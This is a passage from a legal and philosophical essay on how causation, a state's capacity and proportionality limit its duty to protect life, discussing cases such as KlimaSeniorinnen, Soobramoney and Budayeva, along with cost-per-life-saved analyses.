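The Swiss government disputed the last two links, saying that Switzerland produced about 0.1% of the world's emissions and that its omissions could not by themselves have caused the women's suffering. On the third link, the European Court of Human Rights replied that a strict but-for test was unsuitable, because a state's duty in this area is to reduce risks and failing to do so makes those risks worse. On the fourth, it held that each state has its own share of responsibility, which depends on its own capabilities and not on what other states do. Governments make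 the same excuse about other shared dangers, including the race to build advanced AI.

The judges also answered what they called the "drop in the ocean" argument by repeating the real-prospect test. They found by sixteen votes to one that Switzerland had breached the right to private and family life, partly because it had not set proper limits on its emissions. They did not decide whether it had also breached the right to life.

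The answer based on shares is more convincing than the one based on prospects. Switzerland emits roughly 45 million tonnes of greenhouse gases a year. The IPCC's central estimate is that each trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the planet by about 0.45°C. If Switzerland stopped all its emissions for thirty years, it would avoid about 0.0006°C of warming, too little for anyone in Zurich to notice during a heatwave.

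Very small effects can still matter if they reach enough people. In a 1975 paper, the philosopher Jonathan Glover imagined a hundred bandits who each steal a different villager's lunch of a hundred beans. Later, worried about the harm they do, each bandit instead takes one bean from every villager. No villager can notice what any single bandit does, but they all go just as hungry. Swiss emissions may well kill some people when their effects are added up across the world, but most of those people live abroad, outside Switzerland's jurisdiction under Duarte Agostinho. The people within its jurisdiction gain very little from Swiss cuts alone.

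So Switzerland's duty is better understood as a fair share of a joint task, much like the share Murphy thinks each person owes in helping the poor. Swiss residents will be safer if most countries do their part, and a country that does nothing leaves the work to others. This is a good reason to hold Switzerland to its share, but it rests more on fairness than on causation.

### Breach and compensation

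In its climate opinion of July 2025, the International Court of Justice separated the breach of a duty from the damage it causes. A state that fails to exercise due diligence has breached its duty even if no one can trace a particular flood to its conduct. Causation matters when an injured state seeks compensation, because it must then show a "sufficiently direct and certain" link between the breach and its loss. That involves asking whether climate change caused the event and how far the damage can be attributed to the state being sued.

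The judges thought this difficult but not impossible, since scientists can estimate each country's past and present emissions. An injured state may bring a claim against any one of the responsible states without suing the others. Foster, a law professor at the University of Auckland, says the opinion sketches a way to prove causation (Foster, 2025).

The International Court of Justice also held that due diligence under the law of the sea requires states to take measures that are "as far-reaching and efficacious as possible" to protect the oceans. States need not end all marine pollution from greenhouse gases immediately. But they are legally obliged to cooperate, so a state that cannot solve the problem alone must still work with others on it.

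This separation explains how, in cases with many contributors, a state can be at fault for not doing its share even if that share would have changed little. The compensation it owes depends on the harm it caused. But the separation also makes causation a weaker limit on the duty itself.

### How much does causation limit?

Stoyanova thinks the real-prospect test plays very little part in the European Court's reasoning. In *KlimaSeniorinnen and the Question(s) of Causation* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), she complains that the judges stated the test but that it was "completely forgotten" when they found a breach. They never asked what difference any specific measure that Switzerland had failed to adopt would have made to the women in the case.

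For her chapter on causation, Stoyanova examined the Court's judgments from 2023 and 2024 on what states must do to protect life, private life and freedom from ill-treatment. She found that the Court applied the test inconsistently. In Biba v Albania (2024), a thirteen-year-old fired a catapult during a school break and almost completely blinded another pupil in one eye. The Court said that schools must take "appropriate" measures to stop pupils using dangerous objects. It found a breach without first specifying those measures, and did not ask whether a teacher in the playground would have seen the catapult in time.

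*Causation and Breach of Positive Obligations under the European Convention on Human Rights* (Stoyanova, 2025) argues that judges can make causation easier to find by the way they describe a case. If they describe the harm as a risk of injury rather than the injury itself, almost any precaution would have reduced it. If they describe the omission as a failure to take "all necessary measures", it is hard to deny that at least one of those measures would have helped. A narrower description makes causation harder to find, as it did for the majority in *Kurt*.

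Stoyanova's criticism is fair, though it is partly about how the judges write. They could require the applicant to name a measure and then explain, with evidence where there is any, why it had a real prospect of helping. That would have been easy in O'Keeffe, where the missing measure was a way to send complaints to the state. Stoyanova doubts that anyone can fully separate facts about causes from judgments about what a state should have done. She may be right, but a judge can still say which measure was missing.

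Even if a court applied the real-prospect test carefully, the test would not answer the objection that the duty has no end. The objection concerns deaths that the state could prevent, so it already excludes those that the state could not. Bed nets, speed limits and smoke alarms would all pass the test. The test even makes the duty wider than the but-for test would, because it includes measures that would probably have failed.

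Whether a state should act on a small chance of saving a life also depends on how burdensome the action would be. A 2% chance of saving a child is a very good reason to telephone a school but a poor reason to post officers outside every school in Austria for a year. The European Court came close to recognising this in A.P. v Armenia (2024), a case about the sexual abuse of a disabled pupil, when it referred to measures that were "readily available". A state that ignored such a measure has little excuse, even if the measure might not have worked.

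## Capacity: when not all preventable deaths can be prevented

The fourth condition on the duty to protect life is that the state must have had the means to act. If we apply this condition to one death at a time, it excludes very little, because a government that spends billions can pay for nearly any one measure. Austria, for example, could probably have paid to post officers outside every school for a year. But it could not have paid for every such precaution at once, so the condition limits the duty only when we ask which measures the government could have taken together.

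### Two duties and one dialysis unit

The health ministry with money for one dialysis unit can save either the patients in the north or the patients in the south. The principle that nobody has a duty to do the impossible, which philosophers call "ought implies can", therefore allows a duty to each group. But if those two duties add up to a duty to save both groups, the ministry has a duty to do the impossible.

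In *Ethical Consistency* (1965), the philosopher Bernard Williams avoided this result by denying that people who have a duty to do each of two things must have a duty to do both. On this view, the ministry fails somebody whatever it chooses, and its officials have reason to regret it. Another answer is that neither group ever had an unconditional claim to the unit, and that each patient can claim only that the ministry choose fairly among the plans it can afford.

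The second answer suits a legal duty better, because on Williams's view every state would always be in breach. His view is more convincing where the state has already committed help to someone, as with the heart patient whose ambulance the dispatcher diverted. On either view, a state may be able to prevent almost any one premature death, as the objection claims, but it cannot prevent almost all of them together.

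### A budget of 150 million

Suppose a government has 150 million to spend on preventing deaths, and three programmes to choose from. Programme A puts crash barriers on dangerous roads and saves 100 lives for 50 million. Programme B buys ambulances and saves 100 lives for 100 million. Programme C treats a rare disease and saves 20 lives for 100 million. The government cannot afford all three.

| Programmes | Cost | Lives saved |
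|---|---|---|
| A and B | 150 million | 200 |
| A and C | 150 million | 120 |
| B and C | 200 million | more than the budget |
| A, B and C | 250 million | more than the budget |

The government can save at most 200 people. If it treats the rare disease, it has 50 million left, which pays for the crash barriers but not the ambulances, and it saves at most 120. The family of a woman who dies of the disease would be right that the state could have saved her. But saving her would have meant leaving other people to die, and their families would not have been in court to object.

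Programme A saves a life for half a million, B for one million and C for five million, so the government should fund them in that order. Most real programmes can be larger or smaller, and extra spending tends to achieve less because a sensible ministry starts with the worst dangers. Suppose the first 10 million spent on smoke alarms saves 20 people, the second saves 10 and the third saves 5, while the same amounts spent on vaccines save 15, 10 and 4. With 40 million, the ministry should spend 20 million on each and save 55 people. Moving 10 million from smoke alarms to vaccines would save 4 more people through vaccines but 10 fewer through smoke alarms.

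If the last million spent on one programme saves more lives than the last million spent on another, a ministry can save more people by moving money to the first. It can keep doing this until the last million saves the same number of lives in every programme. Economists say that the cost per life saved is then equal at the margin. A ministry can use this rule to divide a budget, but not to decide how large the budget should be.

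### Objections to counting lives

The patients with the rare disease may think this rule unfair. They go without treatment because their illness is expensive to treat, which is not their fault, and the same will happen next year. John Taurek argued in *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977) that when we cannot save everyone, we should give each person an equal chance, for instance by tossing a coin. If the government funded the crash barriers and tossed a coin between the ambulances and the rare disease, it would save 160 people on average instead of 200. It could instead weight the odds by the number of people each programme would save. The patients with the rare disease would then have one chance in six of being treated, and the government would save about 187 people on average. Fairness to these patients may justify saving fewer people overall, but other people would die as a result.

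Another objection is that the rule ignores how badly off people already are. If the patients with the rare disease are the poorest children in the country, it seems right to give them some priority. But to choose C over B, the government would have to give each of their lives more than five times the weight of a life saved by an ambulance. Few people who believe in helping the worst off first would go that far when the people who need ambulances will also die without help.

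The rule also allows no priority for rescues like the trapped miner's. Justice Albie Sachs gave a further reason for that priority in *Soobramoney v Minister of Health (KwaZulu-Natal)* (1997), a case in the Constitutional Court of South Africa about a man with failing kidneys. He wrote that a right to emergency treatment reassures everyone, since anybody may have an accident. This is a good reason to pay for emergency departments even if they cost somewhat more per life saved, though a weaker reason to treat every expensive illness as an emergency.

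### How much could reallocation save?

Governments do not come close to equalising the cost per life saved. *Value of a Life* (Graham and Vaupel, 1981) compared 57 life-saving programmes and found large disparities. *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) collected published estimates for 587 American measures. The National Center for Policy Analysis, an American free-market think tank, reports from this research that heart transplants cost $158,000 for each year of life they added, while controls on radioactive emissions from phosphorus plants cost $5.4 million.

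In 1996 Tengs and John Graham studied the 185 of these measures that had national data. With help from experts, they worked out how widely each was used in the United States. They then estimated that spending the same money on the most cost-effective measures could have saved 60,200 more lives a year. Alternatively, the country could have saved as many people for $31.1 billion a year less. Graham called the existing pattern of spending "statistical murder".

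Heinzerling (2002), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, showed that much of this money may never have existed. Ninety of the 185 measures were environmental, and the US Environmental Protection Agency had put only eleven of those into effect. Tengs said the study had treated only twenty of the 185 as completely unused. The study must therefore have assumed that companies were paying for at least 59 controls that no agency had imposed, and then reallocated that money to other programmes. Tengs replied that companies might have adopted some controls voluntarily. Heinzerling finds this implausible, because a company would gain little from such expensive measures.

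The study also counted some measures several times and ignored illnesses that do not kill. It measured benefits in years of life instead of lives, and reduced the value of future years by 5% annually. If a measure saved a 35-year-old who then lived to 77, the last of those 42 years counted as about an eighth of a year. This discounting makes cancer prevention look like a poor investment, since many cancers appear decades after exposure.

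These are good reasons to distrust the figure of 60,200, and even better reasons not to blame environmental regulators for it. By Heinzerling's account, less than 2% of the gain would have come from moving money around within the Environmental Protection Agency. But these reasons do not show that each life cost about the same to save. Even if the true figure was only a tenth of the estimate, about 6,000 people a year died whom the country could have saved without spending more.

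A state cannot blame scarcity for deaths like these. A government that funds A and C in the example spends its whole budget but saves 80 fewer people than it could have. A government is excused from saving everyone when it lacks the money, but because its money is limited, spending it well matters more.

### Spending that costs lives

A government could fund all three programmes by raising taxes. But taxes and regulations leave people with less money, so they spend less on doctors, safer cars and better food. Broughel and Viscusi (2021) estimate in *The Mortality Cost of Expenditures* that in the United States one extra person dies for roughly every $108.5 million that a policy costs. Their estimates range from $83.1 million to $133.8 million.

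Their earlier working paper, *Death by Regulation* (2017), explains the method. It uses a value of $9.4 million for a statistical life, the sum a government uses in its calculations for preventing one expected death. It also estimates that Americans spend between 8 and 12 cents of each additional dollar on health. If a regulation costs people $94 million, and they would have spent a tenth of that on their health, they spend $9.4 million less on health, which would have been enough to prevent one death. Viscusi has applied the same reasoning to military spending. Vanderbilt University's *Post-9/11 wars may have killed twice as many Americans at home* (2019) reports his finding that this spending may have led to twice as many American deaths at home as in battle.

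Nobody observed these deaths, however. The method assumes that people's extra spending on health prevents deaths as efficiently as the value of a statistical life implies. Researchers who compared incomes and death rates directly got much lower figures for the United States, between $8 million and $26 million. Broughel and Viscusi think those are too low because illness also makes people poor, which explains some of the link between poverty and death. The evidence from sudden wealth is also mixed. One study of Swedish lottery players found that winning reduced their risk of dying, while another found no effect on adult deaths.

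The result also depends on how quickly health spending grows with income. Broughel and Viscusi assume that it rises by 7% when income rises by 10%. If it rose by 16%, the highest estimate they cite, their formula would give one death for every $33 million to $54 million in costs. So the figure of about $100 million is a rough guess, though it would be surprising if making people poorer had no effect on their health.

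If the guess is roughly right, a measure that costs $200 million for each life it saves will cause about two deaths for every one it prevents. A duty to prevent every preventable death, whatever the cost, would defeat itself, because it would require the state to adopt this measure and then to prevent the two new deaths as well, presumably by spending more.

Broughel and Viscusi consider an extreme case, in which the United States spends its entire national income on preventing accidents. In 2014 that income came to about $130 million for each accidental death. They estimate that spending it all this way would cause slightly more deaths than it prevented. The true result would be far worse, because nothing would be left to spend on food.

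This argument defeats only a duty with no limit on cost. Someone who thinks a state should spend $50 million to save a life can accept the estimate and need only count about half a death against each life saved. The case for crash barriers and ambulances that save a life for $1 million would hardly change.

### Twenty dialysis machines

Thiagraj Soobramoney was an unemployed 41-year-old man with diabetes and heart disease. In 1996 he had a stroke and his kidneys failed. He paid for private dialysis until his money ran out, then asked Addington Hospital, a state hospital in Durban, to treat him. The hospital had twenty dialysis machines, some in poor condition, and was using them to treat 85 patients when they should have served about 60. It gave long-term dialysis only to patients eligible for a kidney transplant, and Soobramoney's heart disease ruled him out. Similar rules excluded about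 70% of people with chronic kidney failure.

Soobramoney relied on the right to life and on a clause in the South African constitution that nobody may be refused emergency treatment. The Constitutional Court ruled against him. It held that a permanent need for dialysis two or three times a week was not an emergency, and that the right to health care was limited by the state's available resources. If he had a right to a machine, so did everyone in his condition. A doctor from the hospital had explained that it could not treat them all, and the judges concluded that the programme would collapse if it tried, and nobody would benefit. According to Medical Brief, a South African health news site, Soobramoney died soon after the ruling.

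Sachs agreed with the decision and argued that rationing is part of a human rights approach to health care. He thought that when many people have equal claims to the same machines, a fair way of sharing them defines each person's right. He therefore treated the burden as a limit within the right, even though refusing treatment meant that a man would die.

The same court ruled against the government in *Minister of Health v Treatment Action Campaign (No 2)* (2002). The government estimated that about 70,000 children a year caught HIV from their mothers. Nevirapine reduced the risk of transmission at birth, with one tablet for the mother when labour began and a few drops for the baby within 72 hours. The manufacturer had offered the drug free for five years, but the government limited it to two research sites in each province. These sites covered about a tenth of births in the public health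 system, and doctors in other public hospitals could not prescribe the drug.

The government wanted to test a full package of counselling, formula milk and follow-up care before offering nevirapine beyond its research sites. It also worried that breastfeeding would undo the benefit, that the virus would become resistant and that the drug might be unsafe. South Africa's Constitutional Court found that the drug saved lives even without the full package, and that the evidence did not support the safety fears. The package was expensive, but many hospitals outside the research sites already had testing and counselling, and in those hospitals nevirapine was a "simple, cheap and potentially lifesaving" treatment.

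The two decisions are consistent. Giving Soobramoney a place on a machine would have taken one from another patient, whereas giving a mother a free tablet took nothing from anyone else. But the judges also required measures that would cost money. According to ESCR-Net's *Minister of Health v Treatment Action Campaign (TAC)*, they told the government to take reasonable steps to extend testing and counselling throughout the public health system.

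### Hospitals in Europe

The European Court of Human Rights gives governments even more discretion. *Lopes de Sousa Fernandes v. Portugal* (2017) concerned a man who died after nose surgery and several months of complications. His widow blamed poor medical care. The Court held that in cases of medical negligence the state's duty is mainly to set proper rules for hospitals and make sure those rules work. It found no breach over the death itself, but it found one over the inadequate investigation that followed. It also said that national authorities should decide how to divide a health budget.

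The Court allows exceptions if staff knowingly deny a patient emergency treatment, or if a failure in the hospital system that the authorities knew or should have known about deprives patients of such treatment. In Asiye Genç v Turkey (2015), it found a breach after a premature baby died in an ambulance. One hospital had no room for him and another had no free incubator.

It is hard to say exactly how this differs from the shortage in Durban, which was also well known. The word "emergency" explains part of the difference, but the cost per life may matter as much. A newborn usually needs an incubator for a few days or weeks, so one incubator can save many babies, whereas someone with chronic kidney failure may need dialysis for life.

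### Why prisoners are an exception

The Human Rights Committee says in paragraph 25 of its general comment that states may not rely on "lack of financial resources or other logistical problems" to reduce their responsibility for the lives of people they detain. It applied this rule in Lantsova v Russia (2002). Vladimir Lantsov died of pneumonia in an overcrowded Moscow jail in 1995, a few weeks after his arrest. The Committee held that a state that detains people takes on the responsibility to care for them.

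A state can usually meet this duty because it can decide how many people to lock up. If it can afford decent care for only 10,000 prisoners, it can release the rest or stop arresting people for minor offences. It did not choose how many of its citizens would have kidney failure. It has also made its prisoners depend on it for their safety, as the Croatian police did with the three migrants.

The rule is harder to defend when a prisoner is too dangerous to release and needs expensive treatment. If he gets dialysis because he is in prison while Soobramoney goes without because he is free, the prisoner seems to have gained an advantage from his crime. Soobramoney's freedom to buy treatment was of little use once he had spent his savings. The rule makes most sense for dangers that prison itself creates, such as overcrowding, infection and violence between inmates. If the prisoner would have had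 the illness anyway, giving him the same care as everyone else is fairer than putting him ahead of them.

### Can a state plead a budget it set itself?

Soobramoney's lawyers argued that the state could have found more money for the dialysis unit. The Constitutional Court of South Africa replied that politicians and health officials had to make such choices, and that judges would be slow to interfere with rational decisions taken in good faith. Scott and Alston, in *Adjudicating Constitutional Priorities in a Transnational Context*, argue that the judgment would be a problematic precedent. One worry is that a government could then escape almost any duty by underfunding the responsible department.

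The Court was less accommodating in *City of Johannesburg Metropolitan Municipality v Blue Moonlight Properties 39 (Pty) Ltd* (2011). A private landowner wanted to evict 86 poor people, and the city said it had not budgeted for housing people in their position. The Court held that the lack of a budget did not excuse the city if it should have planned for them. In *City to study implications of Constitutional Court judgement* (2011), the city said the decision might affect its budgets.

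The philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus gave a reason for this approach in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency* (1980). She argued that people who may face conflicting duties should arrange their affairs so that the conflicts do not arise. A ministry with one dialysis unit cannot save everyone today, but it may be at fault for not buying a second unit last year, or for neglecting the diabetes and high blood pressure that damage kidneys. In *Soobramoney*, Justice Tholie Madala suggested a large campaign to educate the public about those causes.

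The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights requires each state to act "to the maximum of its available resources". According to the Constitutional Court of South Africa, the UN committee that monitors this treaty presumes a breach if a significant number of people lack essential food or primary health care. A state that blames a lack of resources must show that it has made every effort to use what it has to meet these basic needs as a priority. The committee also counts help available from other countries as a resource, so a government that turns down free medicine cannot use poverty as a defence.

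It is more sensible to read "maximum" as a demand for priority and evidence than as everything a state could possibly raise, which would bring back the unlimited duty. A government that says it cannot afford vaccines should be able to explain why it can afford to subsidise tobacco. Heinzerling makes a similar complaint about Tengs and Graham, who considered moving money only between life-saving programmes and ignored the country's other spending.

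South Africa's judges declined to enforce a minimum level of services for everyone, because the state could not provide even that immediately and courts are badly placed to decide what the minimum should contain. They ask only whether the government's measures are reasonable, but their caution does not relieve a finance minister of responsibility.

A government can therefore use its limited budget as a defense only if it can also justify the size of that budget. In the example, its 150 million would not cover treatment for the rare disease. If the sums were in dollars and the taxpayers were American, raising another $100 million in taxes would save twenty people and, by Broughel and Viscusi's estimate, cause about one death. The government may still have a good reason not to raise the money, because taxpayers need it for other things. But then it is arguing that saving those twenty people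 costs too much, not that it cannot save them.

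## Proportionality: how much cost is too much

A government that says saving those twenty people would cost too much is relying on the last of the five conditions, that the burden must not be too great for the protection gained. Much of the law on this condition goes back to one sentence in *Osman*, the case of the teacher who shot a pupil's father.

### The burden clause

The European Court of Human Rights said that the duty to protect people from criminals must not impose "an impossible or disproportionate burden on the authorities". Its reasons were that policing a modern society is difficult, people are unpredictable, and the police must choose how to use their staff and money. So not every claimed risk to life obliges the authorities to act.

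The first two reasons mostly concern how little the police can know in advance, which the foreseeability test already covers. Only the third concerns cost, and it does not establish how much cost is too much. Excusing the state from "impossible" measures is easy to defend, but excusing it from "disproportionate" ones is harder, because the state could take them.

Other judges soon borrowed the clause, which was written for a case about detectives and an obsessive teacher. The European Court applied it to the Istanbul rubbish tip in 2004. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights used almost the same words in 2006, when it found Paraguay responsible for deaths in an indigenous community living beside a highway. The Human Rights Committee cites that judgment as authority for the limit in paragraph 21 of its general comment. The clause now helps determine what states owe people whom companies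 endanger.

It fits some such cases better than others. A ministry drafting safety rules has less excuse for getting the balance wrong than a detective who may have an afternoon to decide which of several threats to take seriously, because the ministry has months or years and can find out what each rule would cost.

### Mudslides in Tyrnauz

Tyrnauz is a town in the Russian Caucasus where mudslides are common in summer. In 1999 one damaged the dam that protected the town. That August the agency monitoring the slopes asked the regional disaster minister to repair the dam and set up a warning system. In January 2000 it told the region's prime minister that the town needed observation posts in the mountains even if repairing the dam was impossible. The district head warned of record losses in March, and the agency wrote again on 7 July. Mud hit the town on 18 July, and eight people died, including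 Vladimir Budayev, whose building collapsed.

His widow and other residents took Russia to the European Court of Human Rights, which decided the case in 2008 as *Budayeva and Others v. Russia*. The judges said that the choice of protective measures normally falls within a state's margin of appreciation, the latitude an international court leaves to national authorities. They added that the burden clause should carry even more weight in emergency relief for a weather event, which is beyond human control, than in regulating dangerous activities.

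It makes some sense to give states more latitude over natural hazards than industrial ones. A government can prevent the danger from a chemical plant by refusing it a licence, but it has no such power over natural hazards. The plant's owners also expose their neighbours to a new danger for profit. But if natural hazards deserve more latitude only because they are expensive to reduce, a court that has already included that expense in the state's burden would count it twice by allowing extra latitude.

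Natural and man-made dangers can also be hard to tell apart. In 2001 the operators of a reservoir near Vladivostok released water after very heavy rain, flooding people's homes. In Kolyadenko v Russia (2012), the European Court asked what the authorities had done about the risks of operating the reservoir, although the rain was nobody's fault. The judges in the mudslide case had themselves suggested a better test when they said that a state's duty depends partly on how far it can reduce the risk.

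Russia lost despite the extra latitude, because its authorities had been free to choose among several measures and had taken none. They had set aside no money for repairs between the two mudslides, though they found money in 2001. They gave no reason for failing to set up the observation posts. When the European Court of Human Rights asked what else they had done to protect the town, they described only the dam and a mud channel, neither of which they had maintained.

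The residents also claimed for the loss of their flats, but that claim failed. The Court held that a state need only do what is reasonable to protect property from the weather, whereas its duty to protect life includes doing "everything within the authorities' power". Taken literally, that phrase contradicts the burden clause, which the judges had repeated forty paragraphs earlier. They probably meant only what they said next, that states have less latitude when lives are at stake.

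### Two kinds of latitude

Stoyanova points out that judges use "margin of appreciation" in two senses. The first is a state's freedom to choose among means of protection. A state may protect a town from mudslides by building a dam, installing a warning system or moving the residents, and any court, national or international, should respect that choice. The second is an international court's choice not to examine a decision closely because it thinks national authorities are better placed to make it. In S.H. v Austria (2011), about a ban on using donated eggs in fertility treatment, the European Court said the central question was whether Austria had exceeded its margin, not whether it could have struck a fairer balance.

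A finding that a state has not breached its duty may therefore mean only that the judges did not look very hard for a better measure. Stoyanova argues that a government cannot use this light scrutiny to justify protecting people less well at home.

In cases about a known threat to a particular person, governments seem to get little benefit from their margin. Briggs (2021), in *When Are States (Not) Obliged to Save Citizens’ Lives?*, reports finding many cases that failed because the state had not known of the risk, but none in which the European Court accepted that the state had taken reasonable steps. The judges tend to identify what caused the danger and treat whatever would have remedied it as the reasonable step. In Renolde v France (2008), a mentally ill prisoner who had not been taking his medication killed himself, and the Court expected the prison to have watched him take it every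 day. Briggs thinks this is somewhat harsh on states, because one can always find such a step after a death. British judges defer much more to officials, especially on technical or political questions.

If Briggs is right, the European Court limits this part of the duty mainly by asking what the state knew, and the burden clause adds little. That may be acceptable, because once a prison knows that a man is suicidal, watching him swallow a pill takes little effort. The clause matters more when a ministry knows only how many people are likely to die and must decide how much to spend on saving them.

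### A barge and a formula

In January 1944 a barge called the *Anna C* broke loose in New York harbour, collided with a tanker and sank with a cargo of flour. The bargee, who was supposed to look after her, had been ashore for 21 hours. In United States v Carroll Towing (1947), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether it was careless to leave her unattended. He called the burden of a precaution B, the probability of an accident without it P, and the resulting loss L. Leaving out the precaution is careless if

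B < P × L

Suppose a bargee cost $20 a day, an unattended barge had a 1 in 1,000 chance of sinking that day, and the barge and its cargo were worth $50,000. The expected loss was $50, so the owner should have paid for the bargee. Hand himself judged, without using any figures, that it was fair to expect someone on board during working hours in a crowded wartime harbour.

To apply the formula to deaths, a government needs a sum for L, which the value of a statistical life provides. The US Department of Transportation uses $13.7 million in 2024 prices. The British Department for Transport has used a little over £2 million in recent years.

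The American figure comes from the extra pay people get for dangerous work. If workers accept an additional 1 in 10,000 risk of dying each year for $1,370 more in wages, 10,000 of them together receive an extra $13.7 million, and one is likely to die from the added risk. The British figure rests largely on surveys from the 1990s about what people would pay for safer roads, with additions for lost output and medical costs. Neither figure is what someone would pay to escape certain death, which for most people is everything they have.

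Americans are richer than the British, but not nearly enough to explain the difference. Much of the difference comes from the methods, so a ministry should be wary of rejecting a measure that narrowly fails.

People with less money will usually pay less for safety, so a government that valued lives separately for each income group would build its crash barriers in rich neighbourhoods first. British and American agencies normally use one figure for everybody, which makes more sense as a commitment to equality than as a measurement of what people will pay. In 2003 the US Environmental Protection Agency dropped an analysis that had valued people over 70 at 37% less than younger people, after protests from pensioners.

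The value placed on each death can decide the result. In 1973 the car maker Ford sent the US road safety regulator a calculation about fuel leaks in cars that roll over. Preventing the leaks would cost $11 a vehicle, or $137 million for 12.5 million vehicles. Ford estimated the benefit at $49.5 million, from preventing 180 deaths, 180 serious burns and 2,100 vehicle fires. It valued each death at $200,000, the regulator's own published figure, which consisted mainly of lost earnings. Today's US figure is worth about $1.9 million in 1973 prices. At that value, preventing the deaths alone would have been worth about $350 million, more than twice the cost of the change.

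The formula also leaves out who bears the loss. Suppose that a safety rule would prevent 20 deaths in a country of 60 million people but cost each person £1. At £2 million a life, the benefits are worth £40 million and the rule costs £60 million, so it fails. If everyone faces the same danger, rejecting the rule is not callous, because each person would be paying £1 to avoid a 1 in 3 million chance of death, and many would sensibly keep the pound. But if all 20 victims live next to the same factory, everyone else saves £1 by leaving the factory's neighbours in danger. Someone who believes in a right to life should find the second case much more troubling, although the sums are the same.

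### Gross disproportion

British safety law gives more weight to risk than to cost. Edwards v National Coal Board (1949) concerned a miner killed when the side of an underground road fell on him. His employer argued that preventing this had not been reasonably practicable. Lord Justice Asquith said that an employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and is liable unless it shows that these would be grossly disproportionate to the risk. The Coal Board had not shown this, so the miner's widow won.

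Since 1974 British law has required every employer to keep workers safe "so far as is reasonably practicable", and an employer accused of breaking this rule must prove that it could not reasonably have done more. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), the regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, explained how it applies the rule. It will not normally tolerate a risk of death above 1 in 1,000 a year for workers, or 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public. It regards a risk below 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable. Between these limits, whoever creates the risk must keep reducing it until the cost of doing more is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

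The regulator has never set the ratio of costs to benefits that counts as "grossly" disproportionate. At the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s, its nuclear inspectors suggested that costs could be up to three times the benefits where workers were at risk. For the public, they suggested a factor of two for low risks and ten for high ones.

Suppose a measure costs 30 million and removes a 1% yearly chance of an accident that would kill 50 people, for 20 years. On average, it saves half a life a year, or ten lives over the period, at a cost of 3 million per life.

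| Test | Highest acceptable cost | Must the measure go ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| Costs no higher than benefits, at 2 million a life | 20 million | No |
| Costs up to three times the benefits, at 2 million a life | 60 million | Yes |
| Costs no higher than benefits, at 13.7 million a life | 137 million | Yes |

The measure would still pass the second test if its future benefits were discounted at 3.5% a year, because they would be worth about 14 million at 2 million a life. Whoever pays for it will probably not prevent an accident, because there is an 82% chance that none would have happened in those 20 years without it.

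In practice the British regulator might never reach this calculation. It regards an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its probability is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The risk in the example is fifty times as high, so the operator would have to reduce it or close the plant. Such a limit protects the people next to the factory, because money saved by their neighbours cannot justify a risk above it.

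Below the limit, there are good reasons to require companies to spend more than the plain formula would. Companies create the danger and keep the profit. They also supply many of the estimates, and may be tempted to understate small probabilities. The first reason does not apply to natural hazards such as floods and mudslides, so one could express the latitude in *Budayeva* as a lower multiple for them.

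The case for a multiple is weaker when the money comes from a fixed public budget, because the spending may displace cheaper ways of saving lives. This is much less of a concern when a factory owner pays.

The European Commission thought the British rule required too little of employers. A 1989 EU directive requires them to ensure workers' safety "in every aspect related to the work", without mentioning what is practicable. The Commission asked the European Court of Justice (2007) to declare that Britain had breached the directive by limiting this duty to what is reasonably practicable. According to Agence Europe's *Court accepts “reasonably practicable” qualification in British legislation on health and safety* (2007), the Commission saw the qualification as an escape clause.

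The judges dismissed the case because, according to New Law Journal's *Health and Safety* (2007), the directive does not require employers to be liable for accidents that were not their fault. But they did not approve the test of gross disproportion. The extract from the judgment in the Global Health and Human Rights Database shows they found that the Commission had not explained clearly enough what the duty required, apart from liability after an accident, and so had not proved that the British rule fell short. Stewart (2007), in *The Oracle has spoken*, complained of the ruling's "more than usually Delphic obscurity".

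The ruling concerns employers rather than states, but a court could interpret the Human Rights Committee's phrase "all reasonably foreseeable threats" similarly.

### When the cost falls on other people's rights

Protecting one person can also mean searching, detaining or even killing another. In *Osman*, the European Court of Human Rights added that the police must respect the legal guarantees that limit their powers, including the rights to liberty and private life. This counted in the British government's favour, as the Court would not criticise detectives for giving weight to the presumption of innocence, or for making no arrest when they reasonably believed they lacked sufficient grounds for suspicion.

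Stoyanova argues that courts should keep this kind of burden separate from the burden on public funds. A human right is supposed to protect a person from being sacrificed to the general good, so a state has a better excuse for holding back if it does so to respect somebody's rights than if it does so to save money. The distinction is not always clear, because the money might have paid to protect someone else.

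Some measures are never part of the duty, however many lives they might save. In 2006 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner to save people on the ground. The court held that the state would be treating the passengers as mere objects. For similar reasons, the police have no duty to torture a kidnapper into revealing where he has hidden a child.

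Less extreme measures require a comparison, in which states must justify what they do to people more fully than what they fail to do. Stoyanova illustrates this with Ribcheva v Bulgaria (2021), in which an armed man shot an officer dead during a police operation. Heavier weapons might have made the police safer but would have put the man at greater risk. The state only had to reduce the danger to its officers to a reasonable minimum, while any lethal force against the man had to be absolutely necessary.

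Detention is subject to strict conditions too. In S., V. and A. v Denmark (2018), the European Court allowed the Danish police to hold three football supporters for several hours to stop them from fighting at a match. But it said that such detention must aim to prevent a specific offence, with a known place, time and kind of victim, and that the police must first consider milder measures.

In cases like the Kurt family's, the police may therefore have to act against a violent husband before they have the right to detain him, so they must use milder measures well. Ms Kurt argued that the police should have detained her husband, but they could also have barred him from the children's school. That would have restricted him only slightly more than the order they made.

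The right to life does not automatically outweigh a competing right, even one that seems less important. In 2008 a student at a Finnish college shot ten people dead with a licensed pistol. Relatives of the victims argued that the police should have obtained his medical records. In Kotilainen v Finland (2020), the European Court refused to make such access routine, because people who fear that their doctor will talk to the police may not seek treatment. But it still found a breach, because the police had interviewed the student the day before the shooting about material he had posted online and had let him keep his gun. Stoyanova notes that the Court thought taking the gun away would not have interfered significantly with anybody's rights.

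Restrictions during a pandemic are harder to assess because they burden nearly everyone. Closing schools may slow an epidemic, but it separates children from their friends and, as Stoyanova points out, makes it harder for the authorities to notice abuse at home. She warns that courts may underestimate such harm. The applicant has suffered a definite loss, while nobody can yet identify the children who would suffer if the state had to do more.

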